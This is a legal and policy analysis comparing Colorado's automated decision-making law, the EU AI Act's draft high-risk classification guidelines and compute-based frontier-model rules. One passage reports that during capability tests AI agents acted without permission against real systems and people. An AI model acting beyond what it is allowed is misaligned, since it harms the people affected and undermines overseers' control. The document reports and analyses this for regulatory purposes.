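Colorado passed a broader AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024 but never applied it. That law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2025 the governor, the attorney general and other politicians asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, according to the complaint that xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok language model, filed against the state. The replacement, SB 26-189, was introduced on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It omits the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programs, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

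The new Act lists seven covered domains:

- "an education enrollment or an education opportunity";
- "employment or an employment opportunity", if it may create an employer-employee relationship;
- "the lease or purchase of residential real estate" in Colorado;
- "a financial or lending service";
- "insurance";
- "health-care services";
- "essential government services and public benefits".

Colorado's list includes housing, which has no area of its own in the EU's Annex III, but omits policing and border control, which Annex III covers. Exemptions shorten the list in practice. Most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers subject to the state's own rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

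The Act regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The main duties apply once someone uses it "to materially influence a consequential decision". The test is how the technology is actually used, whereas the EU looks first at the provider's documents.

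An output materially influences a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision and "affects the outcome". It can do so by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count. The Act also excludes summarising or organising information for human review if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that influences the result. An HR department that has an assistant rank applicants would be covered unless another exclusion applies, but one that has it summarise their CVs would probably not be.

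California's rules, which start on the same day, are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. The retailer would fall outside California's rules, but not necessarily Colorado's, if a manager understands the ranking, reviews it alongside other information and has the power to reject it.

A Colorado deployer must tell people that it uses covered technology, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a human review the decision. Developers must describe the technology's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations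 to deployers, and give them instructions for use.

### Colorado's exclusions for makers of general tools

The office assistant may escape these duties through an exclusion for conversational tools. Under the Act, a tool that answers consumers' questions in natural language or generates content for them does not count as automated decision-making technology if it meets two conditions. It must be "not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and it must have an acceptable use policy that prohibits such use. The Act counts employees as consumers, so a workplace assistant could plausibly qualify.

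Whether the exclusion still applies depends on whom the words "by a person" cover. If they include the customer, the exclusion stops applying when the retailer's manager decides to rank applicants with the assistant, and the retailer becomes a deployer with duties. If they cover only those who supply the tool, the assistant remains outside the Act even while it ranks applicants, and the retailer owes them no notice or explanation. Only the broader reading fits the view that whoever puts a model to a listed use should carry the duties. The narrower reading would recreate the European gap, and the customer would escape the duties too.

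A component maker is also not a developer if someone builds its component into covered technology "without the actual knowledge of the person" who made it. Even a component maker that does know may not have to provide documentation, because the disclosure duties apply only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for consequential decisions, or did something similar. A developer's awareness of such decisions matters only if the decisions are consistent with "the intended and contracted uses".

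The Act also limits liability when a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but a developer is not liable for a use that was "not intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The deployer remains liable for its own acts. The Act voids contract terms that protect either company from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. It makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties if the customer used its product in an unintended way. The maker of a general assistant may therefore be able to make a customer that uses it for hiring pay for the maker's own discrimination, which the maker of a hiring tool cannot do.

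### The unfinished rules and xAI's lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and may use them to clarify what "materially influence" means. The draft of 11 August offered two tests. The first counts any factor whose impact on the outcome is more than trivial or incidental. The second counts only substantial factors. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell, the second test would make it easier for businesses to stay outside the Act. The choice of test determines whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered at all, according to *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026), by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

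The interim draft of 6 October adopted the substantial-factor test and made it stricter by adding a presumption. An output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion would trigger the presumption.

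That is true, but the employer can rebut it, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial other information. Somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and a rejected applicant cannot know what the manager read before deciding. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pressed for stronger rules at the time of the public hearing on 26 October.

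Even after 1 January, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act immediately. xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026 under the First Amendment and other parts of the US Constitution, and the federal government joined on its side. On 27 April the court approved a pause on enforcement that also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the final rules. The attorney general may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

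The docket showed no ruling by mid-November. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to file, and the court will need time after that. The order does not limit the pause to xAI, so it appears to protect every company, and the attorney general could not act on violations during the pause even if xAI eventually lost. xAI may also have to rewrite its case, since its complaint challenged duties on algorithmic discrimination that the legislature has since repealed. Jena Griswold, who was elected attorney general in November, will then be responsible for enforcement (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

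### What users can find out about a model

Deployers know how they are using a model but may know very little about the model itself. Colorado's interim draft would require them to name the sources of the personal data behind a decision, including individual data brokers, and would presume that they know the sources their vendors used. The Chamber calls this infeasible for deployers with complex vendor relationships. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint is plausible, especially for a business like a furniture retailer, which is less likely than a large lender to be able to trace its vendor's data. The complaint counts against any scheme that makes deployers answer for the whole supply chain.

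The Act allows for this by requiring deployers to pass on details of the technology and its data only if the developer has supplied them. That is fair to the retailer, but if the developer does not have to provide documentation, a rejected applicant may learn little about the data behind the ranking. Under the August draft, a company that builds covered technology into its own product must obtain the earlier developer's documentation and pass it on. This rule is of little use when the underlying model is not covered technology, because its developer then does not have to supply any documentation.

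The problem is more serious in the EU, where the duties are heavier. A retailer that became a provider could test how its assistant ranks applicants by submitting the same CV under different names and ages, and it could change the prompt or add a second reader. But it could not show that someone else's training data met the Act's quality criteria without help that the original provider may be free to refuse. Users can reasonably be responsible for notice, explanation, human review and testing in their own setting, but duties about how someone else built the model are poorly suited to them.

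### Teachers and HR staff as providers

In CERRE's HR and university examples, a low threshold for a change of purpose would usually make the employer or university itself the new provider, because employees act under its authority. A self-employed recruiter would have no employer to take on the duties.

Article 25 has no intermediate status for the customer of an assistant that is not high-risk. The customer has none of the high-risk duties unless the assistant's purpose has changed, in which case the customer has all the duties of a company that builds hiring software.

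Colorado avoids much of this difficulty by separating deployers from developers. An employer that ranks applicants with covered technology becomes a deployer, with duties to inform and explain. It would normally become a developer only if it supplied such technology or deliberately changed a system's use, and even then the Act excludes companies that develop and use a system only internally. Duties that are easy to trigger do less harm when they require a notice and a human review than when they require a conformity assessment. But the Act requires no impact assessment, so nobody may have tested the assistant for bias before the retailer used it.

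Supervision is also harder when the duties fall on users, who are far more numerous than model developers. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado makes no exception for small organisations or non-profits. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act's first fiscal year, assuming the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally allow 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, but a person who never receives a notice may not suspect that an assistant played a part in the decision.

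### The incentive not to know

Suppose a company sells a component that scores text for many kinds of automated decisions. It keeps the exclusion for makers without actual knowledge as long as it never asks customers what they are building. If it asks, it may learn that one of them is making a hiring tool and lose the exclusion. Knowledge matters less for the maker of a general assistant, because the disclosure duties depend mainly on how it marketed, configured and licensed the product. It could learn that many customers rank applicants with the assistant and still owe them no documentation, as long as its contracts and marketing were directed at other uses and it had not configured the product for that work.

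Supporters of the view can reply that the law seldom holds makers of general tools responsible for everything people do with them. Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes organised by phone, and that liability usually depends on what a company could foresee. But foreseeability is a broader test than actual knowledge. A company that makes an office assistant able to read and compare CVs can foresee that some employers will use it for that, even if the company has never observed them doing so.

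Colorado's legislators used a broader test elsewhere in the same Act. An update to covered technology counts as material if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that it is likely to affect relevant performance or the stated intended use. Applying that test to component makers would remove much of their incentive not to ask how customers use their products, but it would not settle how closely a company must watch its customers or whether it can detect a change of use. For general assistants, legislators would also have to change the rule that ties the disclosure duties to marketing and contracts.

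## The view that an unrestricted general system should count as covering every listed use

Colorado's legislature lets the maker of a general assistant avoid the documentation duties if it directs its contracts, marketing and configuration at other uses. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 is stricter. It would treat a company that sells an assistant for every kind of work as intending the uses listed in Annex III, unless the company consistently rules them out. The assistant would be high-risk from the day it went on sale, even if no customer ever used it to rank job applicants, because a provider has to classify its system before launch.

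This would put the duties on the company that earns money from the assistant's breadth and can change how it works. It would also make customers' duties more manageable. An employer that ranks applicants with an assistant already classed as high-risk has not changed the assistant's purpose, so Article 25 does not make the employer a provider. The furniture retailer would be the deployer of a high-risk system. It would have to arrange human oversight and keep records, but not complete a conformity assessment for a model it did not build.

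### Paragraph 12, clause by clause

The paragraph first lists the evidence an authority would examine: instructions for use, contractual arrangements, terms of service, usage policy, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Article 3(12) of the Act does not mention contracts, terms of service or usage policies. Adding them helps providers as well as authorities, since a company that bans a use often does so in its usage policy.

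These materials must then both present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and fail to consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. A provider can therefore avoid being covered by describing a narrower product, such as an assistant for writing software, or by keeping the broad description and naming the uses it excludes.

If both conditions hold, the Commission would deem the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, meaning it would treat this as true whatever the facts. A provider could not escape by showing that nobody in the company had thought about hiring. The law firm DLA Piper describes the effect as a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which a provider can avoid only by taking clear and coherent steps to exclude the uses across all relevant documentation. The firm thinks this may set a high bar. Freshfields'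 *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), another law firm's summary, says the purpose "may potentially" include high-risk uses, which is weaker than the draft's "will".

Most of the argument is about the next sentence, which applies the rule "in particular" where the high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". A use is feasible if the system can perform it, and foreseeable if the provider could expect customers to try it. A text assistant can rank CVs, and its provider can expect employers to ask it to. It cannot identify a fugitive in a crowd by gait, so it would make little sense to treat it as a biometric system because an advertisement called it "good for anything". But the words "in particular" make feasible and foreseeable uses an example of where the rule applies, not a condition for applying it. The law firm William Fry's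 *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* treats them as a condition, which is the more sensible reading but not quite the literal one.

The paragraph ends by stating that a provider cannot rely on a disclaimer excluding high-risk uses if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" effectively provides for or promotes them. This follows from Article 3(12), which counts sales materials as evidence of purpose alongside the instructions. DLA Piper observes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing. To exclude those uses, they would have to rewrite their marketing as well as their terms.

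A provider could not leave out hiring just because its assistant has many other uses. In paragraph 72, on the Annex III entries that involve evaluating people, the Commission would have providers count such a use whether it is the system's only purpose or one of several. Paragraph 12 is among the draft's general principles, which apply to AI in regulated products as well as to Annex III. An assistant sold without limits on its use could therefore raise the question of whether its provider intended it as a safety component in machinery.

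### Three versions of one assistant

Suppose a company sells the same model, with the same chat window, in three ways.

| Version | How the provider presents it | Classification under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for anything | The website offers one assistant for every task in every department, and no document excludes any use | High-risk |
| Sold for anything, with a disclaimer | The website is the same, but the terms of service forbid hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses | Probably high-risk, and almost certainly so if the marketing features a listed use |
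| Sold with listed uses excluded and restricted | Every document names the excluded tasks, and the product declines requests to rank applicants or grade exams | Not high-risk |

The classification of the first version is fairly clear, but what the provider must do as a result is not. The assistant can rank applicants, grade exams, assess loan requests and research the law for a court. Each task affects different people and calls for different tests, and the provider would need to know whether it must complete all of this work before selling any subscriptions. The Commission leaves compliance to later guidelines. An assistant already on the market when the duties start in December 2027 would be exempt until its design changed significantly. This exemption might not last long, because providers of chat assistants often replace the underlying model.

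The version with a disclaimer depends on whether a slogan can promote a use. If the website shows only emails and meeting notes, the provider could argue that "every task in every department" promotes no particular use, so the sentence about contradicted disclaimers does not apply. But the Commission wants limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials, and this provider has described them in only one document. An authority would probably class the assistant as high-risk. If the website also carried a recruiter's testimonial about faster shortlisting, the provider would have very little basis for its argument.

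For the restricted version, it is unclear how specific the exclusions must be. "Not for high-risk uses under the AI Act" covers every such use, but a personnel manager could not tell from it which uses are excluded. "Do not use this assistant to rank, score or filter job applicants" is much clearer. *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the response to the Commission's consultation from the software trade group BSA, asks for examples of contract terms and documentation that limit high-risk uses consistently enough. The request is reasonable because the draft's section on intended purpose gives none.

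It is also unclear what should happen if the provider of the restricted version learns that customers are bypassing the restriction. Paragraph 12 concerns how a provider presents its system, so the provider's knowledge of actual use would not by itself change the classification. A retailer that ranked applicants despite the restriction might become the provider under Article 25.

### Several components judged as a single system

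A company might try to escape classification by dividing its product into modules. Recruitment software, for example, might use one module to convert CVs into text, a second to extract each applicant's qualifications, a third to compare these with the job advertisement, and a fourth to sort the results. On its own, the first module seems to perform a narrow procedural task, which the Act can exempt.

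Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission would assess all four together. Where the combined purpose or joint outputs of several AI systems "materially influence an individual decision", it would treat the combination as one system, and exemptions for single modules would no longer apply if the whole influences key aspects of the decision. The stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules through system design. This also matters for general-purpose products, because an employer's software supplier might connect a chat assistant to a database of job applications, and neither would rank anyone until the supplier configured them to do so together.

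Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed the outputs that influence the decision. A module that books rooms for interviews would presumably qualify. The converter in the example would have more trouble qualifying, because every later step relies on the text it produces.

Paragraph 90 restates the rule for the exemption but narrows the exemption, apparently through loose drafting. In paragraph 75, the Commission includes agents only if their linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. In paragraph 90, it omits that condition and denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The Commission cites paragraph 72 there, which is about the evaluation of people and has nothing to do with agents, but it almost certainly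 meant paragraph 75. Without a correction, an agent that only filed visa documents into folders could lose its exemption because it is part of an agentic system.

BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a position paper from September, objects that a company could acquire high-risk duties because a customer it does not control built its low-risk component into a hiring tool. This fear is overstated for many components. In paragraph 75, the Commission classifies the combination and does not name the component's maker as its provider. A document converter sold to accountants, for example, has no listed purpose, so it does not depend on an exemption that it could lose.

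The objection is stronger for a firm that made its component for a listed use and relied on the exemption. Suppose the component sorts school applications by the grade applied for, and a customer later connects it to a tool that scores the children. A literal reading of paragraph 90 would make the firm's component high-risk because of what the customer did after the sale, although the Commission explains in paragraph 78 that providers classify their systems before launch.

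Paragraphs 12 and 90 can also compound each other's effects. If the maker of a document converter advertises it for every context and excludes nothing, the converter could count as intended for the listed purposes under paragraph 12, and could then lose its exemption under paragraph 90 once somebody built it into a hiring tool. BSA objects to the two paragraphs together, and their combined effect is a good reason to do so. The Commission could solve most of the problem by stating that whoever assembles the combined system is its provider.

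BSA also argues that the terms are too vague, since "material influence" has no reliable boundary and could extend to an entire business process or platform. In its consultation response, BSA asked for an objective threshold that would exclude standard tools for summarising material and supplying reference documents. It also proposed an exemption for software that classifies whether applicants have the required experience, if a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results. That describes an ordinary CV filter, and Annex III lists the filtering of job applications. Providers need a clearer threshold, but BSA's proposal would remove much of the recruitment entry.

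### BSA's case against paragraph 12

BSA mainly objects that the Commission has turned a test of purpose into a test of capability. A general-purpose system can do many things, and BSA argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If a provider must prevent every such use to keep its system out of the high-risk class, the system's classification depends in practice on what it can do.

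BSA proposes deleting the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. This would change little for the assistant sold for any use, because the preceding sentence already deems it high-risk. The deletion could even widen the rule, because only the deleted words limit it to things the system can actually do.

BSA's request in July went further, proposing that a system not be high-risk if its provider presented it as general-purpose and clearly not designed for specific high-risk uses. Every general assistant fits that description, even one whose maker knows that half its customers are recruiters, so paragraph 12 would have almost no effect.

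BSA also sees a conflict with Article 25, under which a customer who changes a system's purpose becomes its provider. BSA counts any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer as such a change. This assumes that the original purpose did not include that use, which is the point in dispute. Article 25 applies to a change of purpose only if the system was not already high-risk, so somebody has to classify the system first, which is the step paragraph 12 covers.

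This view is still in some tension with Article 25. That article expressly mentions general-purpose systems, so lawmakers evidently expected some of them to start outside the high-risk class. Under paragraph 12, these would mostly be systems whose providers had excluded high-risk uses. But a provider that has clearly excluded those uses does not owe the new provider the help that Article 25(2) normally requires. The duty to help would therefore seldom apply to general-purpose systems, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted.

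BSA argues that a single accountable provider serves regulators and users better than responsibility split along the supply chain. Both paragraph 12 and BSA's reading identify a single provider for an assistant sold for any use, but under paragraph 12 it is the company that sells the assistant, and under BSA's reading it is the customer. The furniture retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel manager asked for the best five of forty CVs, with no inquiry into whether anyone had actually changed the assistant's purpose. BSA reasonably points out that a provider may be unable to see or control what its customers do, but customers cannot see how the provider trained the model.

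The claim that paragraph 12 would "effectively eliminate" the general-purpose category is too strong. The duties for general-purpose *models* in Chapter V would continue unchanged. The Act gives general-purpose *systems* no separate duties that the Commission could abolish, and Recital 85 allows that such a system may be high-risk by itself. Systems with real exclusions would remain outside the high-risk class.

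BSA has a stronger argument when it objects that a change of this size should not come through guidance. The Commission may interpret the Act but cannot add to it. Opinions differ on whether the Commission has tried to do so. William Fry considers the draft "appropriately restrained" in how far it interprets the Act, and thinks the Commission resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly.

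### Whether providers can set real limits

Abel Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, defends paragraph 12 against the large model providers. According to Dantas, the providers argue that a literal reading would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk, because anyone can use such a model for any purpose. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of roughly 180 members that gives the Commission's AI Office independent expertise. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are also members of the Forum, which discussed the draft at its first meeting.

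Dantas calls this a straw man. Under paragraph 12, a system becomes high-risk if its provider presents it as able to do anything and sets no genuine limits, but the paragraph also sets out how to avoid that classification. Providers know how to set limits, because they already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons. In Dantas's view they have three honest choices: comply for the high-risk parts, comply for the whole system, or build a version that blocks the high-risk uses. If they think a use does not belong on the list, they can argue for its removal. Dantas's example is student grading, which a careful system might do more fairly than schools do today.

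The comparison with weapons is only partly convincing. A model can often recognise a request for a nerve agent by its subject, but a request to rank eight people by suitability might come from a recruiter, a football coach or someone casting a school play. A jobseeker may also have good reasons to paste in a CV. A provider could block the most obvious requests, which would stop the retailer's manager with the forty CVs but do much less to stop the staff in CERRE's example, who ask for summaries and gradually begin to compare candidates.

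Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider presents the system and describes its limits, and does not require the provider to block anything. BSA reads it as requiring providers to prevent every high-risk use, and Dantas reads it as requiring a real technical barrier. William Fry similarly warns that contractual exclusions will not protect a provider without "coherent operational substance". All three add a technical requirement to a text about documents. Under the May wording, a provider could probably keep its assistant out of the high-risk class with consistent exclusions in every brochure, contract and manual, even if the product still ranked applicants on request.

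If the rule still covers only documents, providers can comply by editing them carefully, and the retailer's applicants may be no safer than before. If the Commission instead requires restrictions in the product, applicants would be better protected, but the rule would move further from Article 3(12), which defines purpose by what the provider has written and stated. Lawmakers could add such a requirement more securely than the Commission could, and they have already required adequate safeguards in the new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent.

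### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

In paragraph 10 of the draft, the Commission repeats the Act's distinction between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside that purpose. Two paragraphs later, it uses foreseeability to help decide what the intended purpose includes. If a use counted as intended merely because the provider could foresee it, hardly any foreseeable misuse would be left, and the Act would have little reason to define it separately.

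Whether paragraph 12 goes that far depends on how the provider describes its product. There is little conflict when a company sells an assistant for anything, because it has specified an unlimited use in its own sales material, and that use includes ranking job applicants. A provider could reply that Article 3(12) refers to the "specific context and conditions of use", and that a slogan contains no such context. But then a provider could reduce its duties by writing less about its product. There is also no conflict when the provider has clearly excluded hiring. An employer who ranks applicants with the product anyway is misusing it in the ordinary sense, even if this was predictable.

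The difficult case lies between these two and is probably common. The office assistant's maker has described it as help with office work, but has neither claimed that it is for everything nor excluded hiring, which is office work in most companies. To class this assistant as high-risk, an authority would have to infer its purpose from what it can do and what customers predictably want. That is close to the capability test BSA describes. It is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 77, where the Commission equates the intended use with the purpose "as defined by the provider" and concludes that a system without a listed purpose cannot be high-risk under Annex III.

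The Commission could remove most of this conflict by using feasibility and foreseeability only to narrow the rule. A provider that advertised its assistant for unlimited use would then be responsible only for the listed uses that the assistant can perform and customers are likely to try. If a provider described a limited purpose, it would not become responsible for other uses just because they were foreseeable. The office assistant would still be a doubtful case, since people can disagree about how limited "office work" is, but the dispute would be about the provider's own description.

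### The status of the guidelines

Paragraph 12 could still change before the Commission adopts the guidelines. The Commission first consulted on classification in June and July 2025 and held workshops that December. It opened a five-week consultation on the draft in May 2026 and later moved the deadline from 23 June to 23 July. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, which gives the July deadline, describes the text as a draft that the Commission has yet to adopt formally. BSA was still urging changes in September, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The Commission planned to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before adoption.

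The separate guidelines on Article 25 matter almost as much, since they should explain when a customer has changed a system's purpose. In May the Commission was still preparing them and promised more detail on each situation in which a third party becomes the provider. BSA relied heavily on Article 25 in its September paper but did not cite any such guidelines. If the Commission finalises paragraph 12 first, providers will know how to keep an assistant out of the high-risk class before the guidelines explain what makes customers responsible for it.

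Neither set of guidelines can bind a court, so a provider could ignore paragraph 12, classify its unrestricted assistant as ordinary and defend that choice if a national authority challenged it. But Freshfields expects the guidelines to shape market practice and what supervisors demand, and few companies will want to be the test case.

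## The view that duties should follow what a model can do

A provider can keep its assistant out of the EU's high-risk class by rewriting its brochures and contracts, even though the underlying model can still do the same things. Some lawmakers therefore base duties on a model's capabilities, or on a proxy for them, regardless of the field in which it is used.

### What a model carries into every use

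Training gives a model its capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, add that a single application doesn't reveal these capabilities, because one model serves many purposes. The furniture retailer uses its assistant for emails and minutes. The same model might also be able to break into a hospital's network, but neither the retailer nor an authority that inspects hiring software has a reason to test for that. The company that trained the model can test for it before anyone builds a product.

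Developers also make some choices during training whose effects rules on use can only address afterwards. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A developer's training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce them, and if it can, people can generate them wherever the model is available.

A model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to a use that the law could regulate. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two companies that train the most capable models reported that AI agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Testing a model is not hiring, lending or any other use listed in Annex III, so even a very broad reading of the list would not have covered these tests.

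Supervision is also easier when the duties apply to only a few companies. Colorado budgeted for less than half of one extra full-time position to administer a law that applies to employers, lenders and landlords across the state. A part-time official could at least read the safety reports of every frontier developer.

### The EU's tier for models with systemic risk

Chapter V of the EU AI Act takes this approach in two steps. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as much computation. The Commission had first proposed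 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

Providers above this lower line mainly owe documentation and a copyright policy. The systemic-risk duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

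A developer has to plan a large training run and reserve the computers for it, so it can usually tell in advance whether its model will exceed the compute threshold. The Commission expects it to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep counting, because later training adds to the total.

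The provider can try to rebut the presumption in its notification. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that performs far below the leading ones. It can submit actual or forecast benchmark scores and details such as the model's size and training data. The burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk, because a provider must keep assessing and maintaining those safeguards. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees with the company, the duties end when it informs the company, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

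The comparison with "the most advanced models" means the standard rises as the field advances. The provider of a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have a better chance of rebutting the presumption today than in 2024.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmark results and the number of businesses and people who use the model. Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

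Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, test them adversarially (by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). An open-source licence does not exempt them. The Commission expects providers to manage the risks throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the main training run. However, Orrick notes that the guidelines explain little about how the duties apply before a model goes on the market. The agents in the July incidents were being tested at that stage.

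Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often fine-tune someone else's model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under its guidelines, the Commission would treat the company as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It takes as an indication of such a change that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

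The figures for a hiring tool show how high this is. Suppose the original model has 200 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

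The model is therefore in the systemic-risk tier, and the modification threshold is one third of 3 × 10^25, or 10^25. A software firm now fine-tunes the model to rank job applicants. It uses 100,000 old applications of about 1,000 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 300 million tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) = 3.6 × 10^20 operations

This is about 1/28,000 of the threshold. To reach it in a single pass, the firm would need more than eight billion applications, roughly one for every person alive. The retailer's manager, who only typed a request into the office assistant, used no training computation.

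If the firm does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original training took, it uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 for a model in the systemic-risk tier and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these figures without explaining that they are only a fallback. Even with the fallback for the systemic-risk tier, the firm in the example would use less than 1/9,000 of the threshold amount.

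The Commission set a relative threshold because fine-tuning a large model on a given set of data takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one, so a fixed figure would have treated otherwise identical projects differently depending on the model's size. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold today and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

Because the firm behind the hiring tool has turned a general model into a recruitment product, it has the duties of a high-risk provider however little computing power it used for training. If it did cross the one-third threshold, it would also have to document its new training data, adopt a copyright policy for that data and, because the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, take on the systemic-risk duties. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* advises companies below the threshold to record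 why their changes do not make them model providers.

The threshold matters more when the new use is dangerous but not listed. Someone might download an openly available model and use little compute to train it to stop refusing requests about pathogens. This would not count as a significant change under the compute indicator. But the Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat that person as a provider. It would first have to find out about the modification, and a modifier who looked only at the compute figure would see no reason to notify anyone.

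The original developer might have to consider such changes too. The Commission justifies placing duties on those who make large modifications partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will alter the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee smaller and more common changes, including attempts to remove safeguards. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the Commission may attribute the modification to the developer, depending partly on who controls the model's weights (its parameters).

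### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both cover "frontier models". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment was signed on 27 March 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has safety duties for systems above a compute threshold and separate duties for high-impact fields.

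| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | Harm that the duties address |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, as a rebuttable presumption | The Commission can designate models below the threshold | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26, including fine-tuning | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
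| RAISE Act | More than 10^26, including fine-tuning | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The same figures as in SB 53, from a single incident |
| AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | A power to designate and a test based on the context of use | Risks over the system's whole life, with no minimum number of victims |

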